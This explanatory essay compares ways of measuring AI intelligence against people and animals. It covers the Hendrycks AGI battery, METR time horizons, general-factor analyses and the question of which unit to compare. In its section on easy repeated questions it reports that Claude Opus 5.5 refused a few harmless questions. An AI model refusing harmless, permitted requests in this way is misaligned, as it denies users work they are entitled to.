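Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published a much more detailed battery, *A Definition of AGI*, in October 2025. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which extends Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory by analysing how people's scores on different tests correlate, and most major intelligence tests now follow it.

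Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the total. The table gives the scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history and common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding a fact in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
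| Working memory | Reordering a short list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognizing speech and rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading or reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

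The general knowledge and memory retrieval tests roughly correspond to accessible information. In the retrieval tests, both models scored four out of six on fluency tasks, such as listing many uses for a pencil, and zero out of four on avoiding hallucinations. The hallucination tests include a question about Napoleon's main strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

Flexibility is harder to judge from the total score. On-the-spot reasoning includes deduction, induction, planning, understanding other people's beliefs, and adaptation. Adaptation is the part closest to reversal learning and set-shifting, and the evaluators test it with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Adaptation is worth one mark out of 100, and GPT-5 did not get it. Yet Hao and colleagues had found that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed as many rules as people did when it saw the cards as text and reasoned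 step by step. The pass mark or the way the cards were presented may explain the difference.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the battery as a whole is broad because it covers many domains, but that a system can pass it without transferring its skills to new conditions.

### Memory, notes and search engines

The zero for long-term storage depends on what counts as part of the system. A model with frozen parameters can still remember yesterday's grocery list if its software saves a note and puts it back into the context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long context windows hide the lack of lasting memory, and that search engines hide unreliable recall. In their view, a context window requires too much computation and becomes too unwieldy for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

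Google DeepMind, by contrast, proposes testing the system that people use, including its built-in tools. Both choices are reasonable, but they suit different questions. Someone who wants an assistant to remember a shopping list has little reason to care whether the list is in its parameters or in a file, but to find out whether a model can learn a new profession over several months, one needs to know whether notes are enough.

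In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so many of the marks are probably out of date, especially those for vision and reasoning. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a commentary on the battery, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argued that ordinary engineering would probably fix most of the gaps, but that long-term storage needed a breakthrough. Khoja, a co-author of the original paper, gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model would need at least half the marks for storage to reach 95%.

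### How far the total moves

Weighting the ten abilities equally is a choice, and other weights give different totals. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics get 20% each, and the other seven abilities split the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5's total rises from 57% to 74%. If reasoning, working memory and long-term storage get 20% each instead, its total falls to 48%. For GPT-4, the same two sets of weights give 41% and 18%.

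GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The total is therefore a fair way to rank these two models, but it is a poor measure of how far GPT-5 was from human level, because the result varies by 26 percentage points depending on the weights.

An average also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system can then appear general while failing completely at something essential. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

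average with exponent *p* = (mean of *s*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

where *s* is the score on each ability. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. For example, a system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another has an ordinary average of 50. When *p* is close to 0 the result is 30, and when *p* is −1 it is 18. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score falls from 58% (he used a slightly different set of marks) to 24%, and GPT-4's falls from 27% to 7%.

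The objection is sound, but the new number depends on what Fourati substitutes for zeros. With *p* at 0 or below, a single zero makes the whole result zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. He reports 16% for GPT-5 at *p* = 0, which corresponds to giving it a millionth of full marks for long-term storage. A hundredth of full marks would raise the result to about 39%. These tests can't distinguish a millionth of full marks from a hundredth, so the 24% is no more objective than the 57%.

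Fourati also points out that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, between 10% and 18%, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because nothing suggests that percentages on the two scales should agree. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia, and recommend reporting the full profile of scores.

### Profiles and demand scales

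Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind do not give a total score. Their ten faculties are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and monitoring of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Knowledge is not a separate faculty. Memory means storing and retrieving information over time, while learning means acquiring new knowledge through experience and instruction. Because the faculties are scored separately, a model that knows a great deal but cannot learn anything new would still get a low score for learning.

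The proposal has three stages: test the AI system on a range of tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of people, and see where the system's results fall in the human distribution. It is more a plan for measurement than a finished battery. When Google announced the plan in March 2026, it also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of five of the faculties, according to the news digest Endigest.

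*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales that rate what an individual question demands, generally from 0 to 5 or more. Some scales cover knowledge of subjects such as the natural or social sciences. Others cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and metacognition, and a few cover features such as task length. A language model then applied the scales to about 16,000 questions from existing tests.

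For instance, a question about the melting point of an obscure compound might rate high on scientific knowledge and zero on logical reasoning. A puzzle about who sits next to whom at dinner would have the opposite ratings. The researchers plot how often a model succeeds at each level of a demand. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

This method comes closer than the other batteries to separating knowledge from reasoning, because it can do so within a single question. The ratings also helped predict whether a model would answer a new question correctly, and did so better than methods that used only the question's text, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task.

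The main difficulty is that the same question can require different abilities from different test takers. A child has to reason through Horn's puzzle about the hospital patients and their shoes, but someone who has studied algebra can solve it with a routine method. A model whose training text included the puzzle may need neither reasoning nor algebra. The scales rate the abilities a question appears to require, which may not be the ones a model used to answer it.

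### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *AI Evaluation* (2014) explains why this is a problem for any battery. Tasks are measuring instruments that researchers can define exactly, but abilities are constructs that they have to infer from results on many tasks.

Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very difficult questions, shows how a test of reasoning can also measure knowledge. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, started with 144 candidate questions from the exam and removed 45 that did not require several steps of physical reasoning, including some that asked for details of little-known theories. A model with a good memory but no ability to reason could have answered some of the removed questions.

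The researchers also found that 16 of the official answers to the remaining 99 questions were wrong or physically impossible. A physicist who answered every question correctly would therefore lose up to 16 marks on this part of the exam, and a model that reproduced the official errors would gain marks. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra's score on the full exam as 57.2% with tools. That score combines recall, reasoning and tool use.

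Perception can affect the results too. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known test of fluid intelligence, people complete a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people on the original images, but scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when given written descriptions of the same puzzles. An engineer also found that enlarging ARC puzzles without changing their logic made models do much worse. Much of what looked like weak reasoning was evidently trouble reading the picture, although a written description may also make a puzzle easier by picking out the relevant features.

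Scores on Bugaud's rodent tasks also changed with the interface. An evaluator can check for this by presenting the same problem in several ways. If the score changes a lot, the test is measuring something besides the intended ability.

### Leaked questions

A reasoning test can end up measuring memory if the model was trained on its questions. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes inflate their scores by training on material identical or very similar to a test. They recommend rephrasing the questions or using different ones of the same kind.

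A large drop after rephrasing is good evidence that a model had memorized the wording. The absence of a drop is less informative, because practice on similar problems can also raise a score, as with ARC. Publishers of psychological tests try to limit practice by keeping the questions secret. But Raven's matrices and the card-sorting test are old, and a model has probably read descriptions of them that most human test-takers have not.

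Hendrycks and colleagues try to make their battery last by describing tasks instead of fixing a list of questions. Evaluators can use the best tests available and judge for themselves whether a model can do the task. This makes leaked questions less damaging but results harder to reproduce, because two evaluators may choose different tests or set different pass marks.

### The people on the other side of the comparison

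Test batteries set their human reference values in different ways. The AI IQ scale used one person of each age. Hendrycks and colleagues compare models with a well-educated adult but did not give the battery to a group of adults. They explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a college degree requires. Very few people would reach it. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore does not mean that it was 57% as capable as a typical graduate.

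The representative sample that Burnell and colleagues propose would give more meaningful results, because one could say that a model outperforms, for example, 80% of adults at a task. This may still be the wrong comparison for specialized knowledge. Most adults know little about drug interactions, so a model could outperform 95% of them and still know less than a pharmacist.

People's scores also depend on their effort and the test conditions. They get tired and make slips, particularly when they aren't allowed to use a calculator or search engine. Researchers can easily call a task simple for people when nobody has measured how often people get it wrong.

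### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) reports a test of how reliably models answer easy questions. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers gave every question to each of 18 models six times, without tools.

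An ordinary score is the share of single answers that are correct. The stricter score is the probability that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. For one question with *c* correct answers out of six, the probability that four answers drawn at random are all correct is

(number of ways to choose 4 from *c*) ÷ (number of ways to choose 4 from 6)

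A model that is right five times out of six would ordinarily score 83%, but this formula gives 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. The researchers multiply the results for the four questions to get the family's score.

| Model | Single answers correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
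| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The first five models average 86% on the stricter score. A model can lose marks by getting a question right on only some attempts or by getting it wrong every time. Across all the models, each accounted for about half of the lost marks. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were on questions it got wrong every time. It would answer 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% correctly all four times.

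These blind spots are mostly visual. About 73% of all wrong answers came from errors such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. Gemini 4 Carbon's stricter score rose from 55% at low effort to 98% at high effort on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Some of the losses were unrelated to ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer a few harmless questions. Counting those refusals and other missing answers as correct would raise its stricter score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

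A smaller group of errors, 8% of wrong answers, bears directly on flexible use of knowledge. In these, the model either accepted a false premise or gave the learned answer to a familiar puzzle, missing a detail that the researchers had changed.

The results do not show that people are more reliable. Four people answered each original question without tools, and the researchers kept only questions that at least three of them had solved. Even so, 90.8% of the human answers to those questions were correct, which is lower than the best models' single-answer scores. The researchers did not give people the variants or ask them the same question repeatedly. If a person made errors at the same rate and each error was independent, they would get 16 answers in a row right 21% of the time. People's errors probably cluster, so the true figure would be higher, but it could easily be below 86%.

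The selection of questions also made the test harder for the models, because the researchers used only questions that had caused at least one error in a group of earlier models. Most of the 18 models in the final test came out later and played no part in that selection, but the questions still concentrate on known weaknesses. The 86% therefore measures reliability on those weaknesses and not on everyday requests.

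### Abilities that go together in people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. This lets them draw broad conclusions from a short test. Someone with a large vocabulary, for instance, probably also reasons fairly well.

Scores tend to rise together in models too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and co-workers, which found that many capabilities rise with the amount of computation used in training. But this correlation may be weak evidence of how the abilities depend on each other. Among children aged 4 to 16, shoe size and vocabulary would be strongly correlated because both increase with age. Developers likewise tend to improve many things at once when they build a larger model.

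Comparing models of similar size is more informative, and it shows that the abilities improve at different rates. Li found that at a given size, scores on difficult science questions rose by about two points a month, while recall of obscure facts hardly changed. GPT-5 scored nine out of ten for general knowledge and zero for storing anything new. People acquire knowledge by storing it, so they normally show that combination only after a brain injury or illness.

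Kelly and colleagues also found that people and models differed in which kinds of questions they answered most accurately. On all 315 candidate questions, people were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%). On the original questions in the final set, the 18 models were most accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions (98%) and least accurate on visual ones (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The size of this correlation may not apply to other tests, because the researchers had chosen questions that made models fail, but a question's difficulty for people is still a poor guide to its difficulty for a model.

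An evaluator therefore can't safely infer an AI system's other abilities from tests of a few, as a psychologist often can with a person. Each ability needs its own test, and so does each way of presenting the problem.

### Measuring tasks by human time

METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI systems, avoids classifying abilities and rates tasks by how long they take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. People with relevant skills complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and the researchers record their times. They then give the tasks to a model and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time:

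success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. The horizon is measured in human working time, and the model itself may finish a ten-hour task in a few minutes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR estimated that it was doubling every 3.6 months.

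As with *Humanity's First Exam*, the result changes greatly when the evaluator requires more reliability. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could work independently on 12-hour tasks at 50% reliability, but only on 70-minute tasks at 80%. If these figures come from a curve like the one above, *b* is about 0.6, and the model would reach 95% reliability only on tasks of about five minutes. The five-minute figure is an extrapolation that a few faulty tasks could distort, but it shows why a long horizon does not mean someone can leave a model unsupervised for that long.

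A time horizon combines knowledge and flexibility without separating them. One task may take a person three hours because it requires many steps of reasoning, and another because they have to read an unfamiliar manual. A model that has already stored the manual's contents can skip most of the second task. Knowledge also affects how long people take. Kwa and colleagues found that on one set of real software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A problem that takes a maintainer ten minutes would therefore count as a task of 50 minutes to three hours if the contractor's time were the reference.

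The tasks also give limited information about adapting to change. Kwa and colleagues rated them for "messiness", which includes surroundings that change during the task and mistakes that cannot be undone. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, and few of the tasks were as messy as ordinary work. An evaluator could test how much of a long horizon depends on flexibility by changing one requirement halfway through a task that a model usually completes, then comparing the model's drop in performance with that of a person facing the same change.

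## Arguments over whether one scale can cover both

METR's time horizon puts very different tasks on one scale by measuring them all in human working time. Several philosophers and scientists doubt that any one scale can compare the intelligence of systems as different as rats, people and language models, especially if it has to count both knowledge and flexibility.

### Strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people at some tasks and falls well short of them at others. Her examples include chatbots that have absorbed more text than anyone could read but have trouble counting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on this idea. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning that AI's pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike ours. Their argument against a single scale goes roughly like this:

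1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
2. A system can be very good at achieving some goals in some environments and very bad at others.
3. There is no neutral way to sort goals and environments into types, or to decide how much each type should count.
4. Any ranking of minds along one line therefore depends on arbitrary choices.

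People tend to overlook how much their own success depends on their surroundings. A server running a language model would achieve nothing in a desert without power, just as a person would achieve nothing in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to crystallized and fluid intelligence, which they regard as very different capacities, with no natural way to convert an amount of one into an amount of the other.

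We may learn little about a system's general ability from one absurd mistake. An image-recognition program that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so does a person who falls for an optical illusion. We may learn equally little from a high score on an IQ test.

The argument still allows some rankings. If one system does at least as well as another on every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, as GPT-5 did against GPT-4. The weights matter when each system is better at some tasks, as with a rat and a language model.

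### One number for many benchmarks

The best reply is that the choice of weights matters less if abilities rise and fall together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a common factor, *g*, to explain why people's scores on different tests tend to do so. To find such a factor, researchers typically find the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test takers. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one factor usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

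The figures for AI models are mostly higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks (standard AI tests). Krakauer found 90% on five benchmarks, but with only 19 models. He also cites 66% from Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models.

The research group Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between rankings was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.68 even for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, so one number can evidently predict a lot about a language model. Epoch AI therefore combines 39 benchmarks into a single index and publishes curves that convert a model's index value into an expected score on each test.

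Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test. Krakauer corrected for this by measuring how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. The factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so general progress over time explains only a small part of the factor's share. But the correction does not remove differences in size or budget between models released at the same time.

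Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the common factor in AI benchmark scores, both of which would produce much the same results. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and the scores rise together because customers want all of them.

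Epoch AI found that the main factor explained only about half the variation in its data. A smaller second factor was associated with good results on tasks such as operating a computer, but weaker results on vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. That fits the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but the second factor was barely distinguishable from chance.

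Krakauer thinks the common factor has been weakening as developers specialize. Its share was 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. These samples are too small to establish a trend. He also argues that skills trade off against each other, because the scores have an average correlation of −0.24 once he removes the common factor. But the calculation would produce a figure close to this even if no skills traded off. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the factor, so what is left of a model's five scores after removing it must add up to about zero. Five equally variable numbers that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

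A much larger study found mixed evidence for a single scale. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested several possible structures on results from more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks. They settled on one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They also found that improvement with size on one benchmark can accompany worse performance on another. Many of the models were modified versions of the same few, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

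All this weakens Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument against ranking language models on one scale, but it does much less to weaken their argument against comparing models with people that way. As Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out, a factor of this kind describes the group that researchers tested and can change with the group. It also reflects only abilities on which the group's members differ. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model in a sample did the same, that ability would have no effect on the factor, even though it is one of the clearest differences between language models and animals.

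### Evidence from animals

Researchers have found similar factors within some animal species. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* cites experiments in which one factor accounted for 38 to 43% of the variation among mice on five learning tasks. Results have been similar for most bird species, but two factors were needed to describe the results for song sparrows. Among primates, one factor was enough for 22 cotton-top tamarins, but not for chimpanzees in a larger set of tests.

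These percentages are close to the human ones, but they may not reflect the same thing. The tasks for mice were nearly all spatial, so a mouse that was good at one would tend to be good at the rest. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* notes that a single mechanism, such as learning to associate a signal with a reward, could also make scores on different tasks rise together. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* adds that animals may rely more on such associations and people more on rules.

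Comparisons between species give very different answers depending on the data. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, describe an earlier comparison of 24 groups of related primate species in which one factor accounted for about 85% of the variation. In another, covering 62 species, one factor accounted for over 65%. Both used other researchers' published group-level results, which hide differences between individuals.

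Amici and colleagues analysed individual results from 99 apes and monkeys of seven species. The animals did 17 tasks, such as remembering which cup hid some food or reaching around a clear panel instead of straight at it. General differences between species accounted for 17% of the variation, and differences specific to one kind of task, such as memory or self-control, accounted for another 17%. A species could therefore be good at one kind of task without being equally good at the others.

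The evidence suggests that some animals are better than others across many tasks, but a single score would leave out most of the variation between them. None of these studies gave animals and AI systems the same tests, so they can't show that one factor would cover both.

### Five kinds of nervous system

In *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023), Barron, Halina and Klein compare animals by how information flows through their nervous systems. They identify five major changes in this flow, each of which made new kinds of learning possible.

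| Type of system | Example | How information flows | What the animal can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | Jellyfish, hydra | Through a loose net of nerve cells, with no brain | Coordinate its body, get used to a repeated stimulus, and in some cases learn simple associations |
| Centralized | Flatworms, nematodes | From the senses through a brain to the muscles, mostly in one direction | Combine several senses, generalize, and learn what matters in a particular context |
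| Recurrent | Insects | In loops, with later stages affecting earlier ones | Hold information in mind, link events separated in time, and learn simple abstract relationships |
| Laminated | Birds, rats, octopuses | Through several sets of loops working in parallel | Use the same information for several purposes, learn long sequences, and predict the results of actions |
| Reflective | Humans | Through pathways that the system can itself represent and change | Work out a better way of doing a task, and follow or give instructions in language |

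To choose a colour that matches one it saw a few seconds earlier, a honeybee must keep the first colour active in its brain. The loops make this possible by keeping signals circulating. A brain where information passes straight from the senses to the muscles has much less to keep the colour active.

Barron and colleagues suggest that each change first spread because it did an existing job more efficiently. A network with loops can use the same cells several times, while a one-way network needs extra layers to do the same work. New abilities could evolve once the structure was in place.

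Barron and colleagues don't rank the types in the table, even though each depends on the one before and supports more kinds of learning. They call the transitions "cumulative but not progressive", and each transition has drawbacks. A centralized nervous system is more vulnerable to damage than a nerve net, and networks with loops take more training. In The Conversation, they point out that a bee with under 20 minutes of total flying time can find its way kilometres from home, while a human infant takes a year to start walking.

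Both readings are partly right. The table does rank nervous systems by the range of learning they can support, and Barron and colleagues themselves credit reflection with "unparalleled flexibility". But the table doesn't show how much any animal knows or how well it copes with its own surroundings, and it puts a goldfish and a chimpanzee in the same row.

AI systems are hard to place on the same scale as biological ones. Barron and colleagues compare centralized brains to simple artificial networks that pass information in one direction, but they do not classify language models. They also say an ordinary computer is capable of reflection, because a program can change its own instructions, though programmers rarely use this ability.

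A language model could plausibly go in several rows. To produce each token, it typically passes information forward through its layers once, like a centralized brain. It then adds the token to its context window and starts again, which creates a loop. If software also lets it rewrite its own plans and save code for later use, as Frieder's game-playing agents did, the whole system has something like reflection, even though the model's parameters stay the same. The evolutionary order doesn't carry over to AI, because engineers can add these features in any order, and a machine may have a later one without all the earlier ones.

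### Language models as cultural technologies

Another group of researchers doubts that language models belong on a scale of intelligence at all. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and two colleagues made this case in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), which extends the view that Gopnik and her co-workers drew from their experiments on using objects in new ways. In outline:

1. A language model learns from text and pictures that people have produced.
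2. It summarizes and recombines this material, and so gives its users access to what other people know, as writing and libraries do.
3. It makes no sense to ask whether a library is more intelligent than its readers.
4. It therefore makes no sense to ask this about a language model.

Millions of people recorded the knowledge that a model stores, which is why it can hold so many facts without having lived through any of the events it describes. The model therefore does not deserve sole credit for that knowledge.

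The mathematical results of 2026 are a difficult test for the second premise. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours and that a computer had checked the proof (*Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

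These proofs were not already in any library, so the second premise is false if it means that a model can only pass on what people already know.

A weaker version is still reasonable, because the models learned their methods from human mathematics. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* that AI-assisted searches had set new records for a property of certain curves by using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Human mathematicians also learn from books and colleagues, though, and nobody concludes from this that they merely store knowledge.

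Gopnik and her co-workers emphasize a different kind of discovery most, in which a child learns how something works by handling it. Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof, so an agent can try thousands of ideas without touching anything. The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence that AI can discover new things where a computer can check the answer, but weaker evidence about learning how an unfamiliar object behaves. The ARC-AGI-3 games come closer to testing that kind of learning because a model has to learn by acting, though only in a small simulated world.

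### Doing more with less

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) accept that language models may surpass people at many tasks, but deny that this makes them intelligent. They define intelligence as solving a wide range of problems quickly and economically, with a few ideas that the solver can adapt to new uses. Their example is the inverse square law, by which an effect falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Physicists use this one idea for gravity, electric forces and sound.

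A calculator contains many efficient methods but can't adapt any of them to a new purpose. Krakauer and colleagues call this kind of ability doing "more with more". They argue that language models, with their enormous parameter counts and training sets, have so far shown only this kind. They conclude that high scores on many tasks are evidence of capability but not of intelligence.

In one example, Krakauer and colleagues compare people with monkeys. Both can learn two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols by trial and error, and their brains come to represent the two sets in a similar way. But a person who hears the rule in words can reach the same state in minutes. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated this in a language model. Models do change their behaviour after an instruction, as GPT-5.5 did on Ye's tool-switching test, but that result does not show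 whether the model's internal workings changed as a person's do.

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human thinking would fail this standard too. He cites an experiment by Gick and Holyoak in which people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also damage healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some of the people had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. In one version, only 3 of 15 people found the solution when nobody told them the story was relevant. In another, everyone who was told to use the story succeeded.

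Human experts often have trouble transferring what they know to new tasks. Radiologists, who search medical images for a living, did no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the more expert players had more trouble adapting. Kilov concludes that much expertise is a large collection of specialized responses, which looks flexible because an expert has met so many situations before. He argues that if this counts as intelligence in people, it should also count in an AI system made up of many specialized skills.

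Kilov's evidence makes it hard to treat economy as a requirement for intelligence, but it doesn't show that people and models are equally economical. Gick and Holyoak's participants needed only one story and a hint, and Kilov agrees that people sometimes transfer a principle between fields. His example of bridge players also shows that a large store of knowledge can reduce flexibility, so a scale that simply added the two would miss how they interact.

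If one uses "more with less" as a single scale for both, dividing the range of problems solved by the resources used, the result depends on which resource is counted. In the adapted setup for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than people but did not cost less. Counting training data or energy would give other results. Combining these resources into one measure requires weighting them, which brings back the problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised.

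### What counts as one system

Even if researchers agreed on a scale, they would still have to agree on what to compare. They could score a single model, a model with its tools, or thousands of copies working together, and compare it with a single person, a person with a library, or a whole profession. If the result depends on these choices, no single comparison can settle whether AI or people are ahead.

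Hinton argued that identical copies of a model can learn from different data and then share the changes to their parameters, so each copy benefits from what all of them learned. He compared this to 10,000 people who automatically know whatever any one of them learns. Brains can't share knowledge this way because no two are wired alike, so one person's synapse strengths would be useless in another's brain.

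At 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters holds 2 trillion bits. A person communicating at 10 bits a second would need more than 6,000 years to pass on that much.

Krakauer and colleagues point out, however, that people teach each other mathematics with a few drawings or symbols rather than by sharing synapses. A short explanation can be enough because the listener already understands so much. The copies' advantage also applies mainly during training. Once developers freeze the parameters, copies have to share new information through messages and files, much as people do.

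Krakauer argues that intelligence belongs to a person or model together with its tools. He compares testing a modern model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. People, he says, owe most of their distinctive abilities to writing, mathematics and institutions, which developed without much change in the brain. His view makes sense for predicting what the combination can do, but separate tests are still useful because they show what the person or model can do if a tool fails.

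The Navier–Stokes result shows how a comparison can depend on the unit chosen. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours amount to 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for the problem in 2000. As an illustration, if 100 mathematicians had each spent a tenth of their working time on it since then, they would have spent a total of 260 working years.

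| What one compares | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the calendar | Solved in 88 hours | Unsolved after 26 years |
| Total working time | 440 years | 260 years, in the invented example |
| One agent and one mathematician | Unknown | Unsolved by any one person |

AI is thousands of times faster in calendar time. The agents put in more total working time than the mathematicians in the example, though they also solved the problem. The second comparison is rough because an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a person's, but it suggests that much of the speed came from having many agents work at once. The result doesn't show whether one agent is a better mathematician than one person.

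A research funder might reasonably care only about the first row, or about the cost. Someone comparing an individual model with an individual person needs the last row. Increasingly, the unit being compared may also be a mixture of people and AI. In November 2026, Terence Tao described a proof by Buckmaster and Alpöge that infinite speeds can arise even without an outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge had relied heavily on AI for the proof, so it can't be counted simply as a human result or an AI one.
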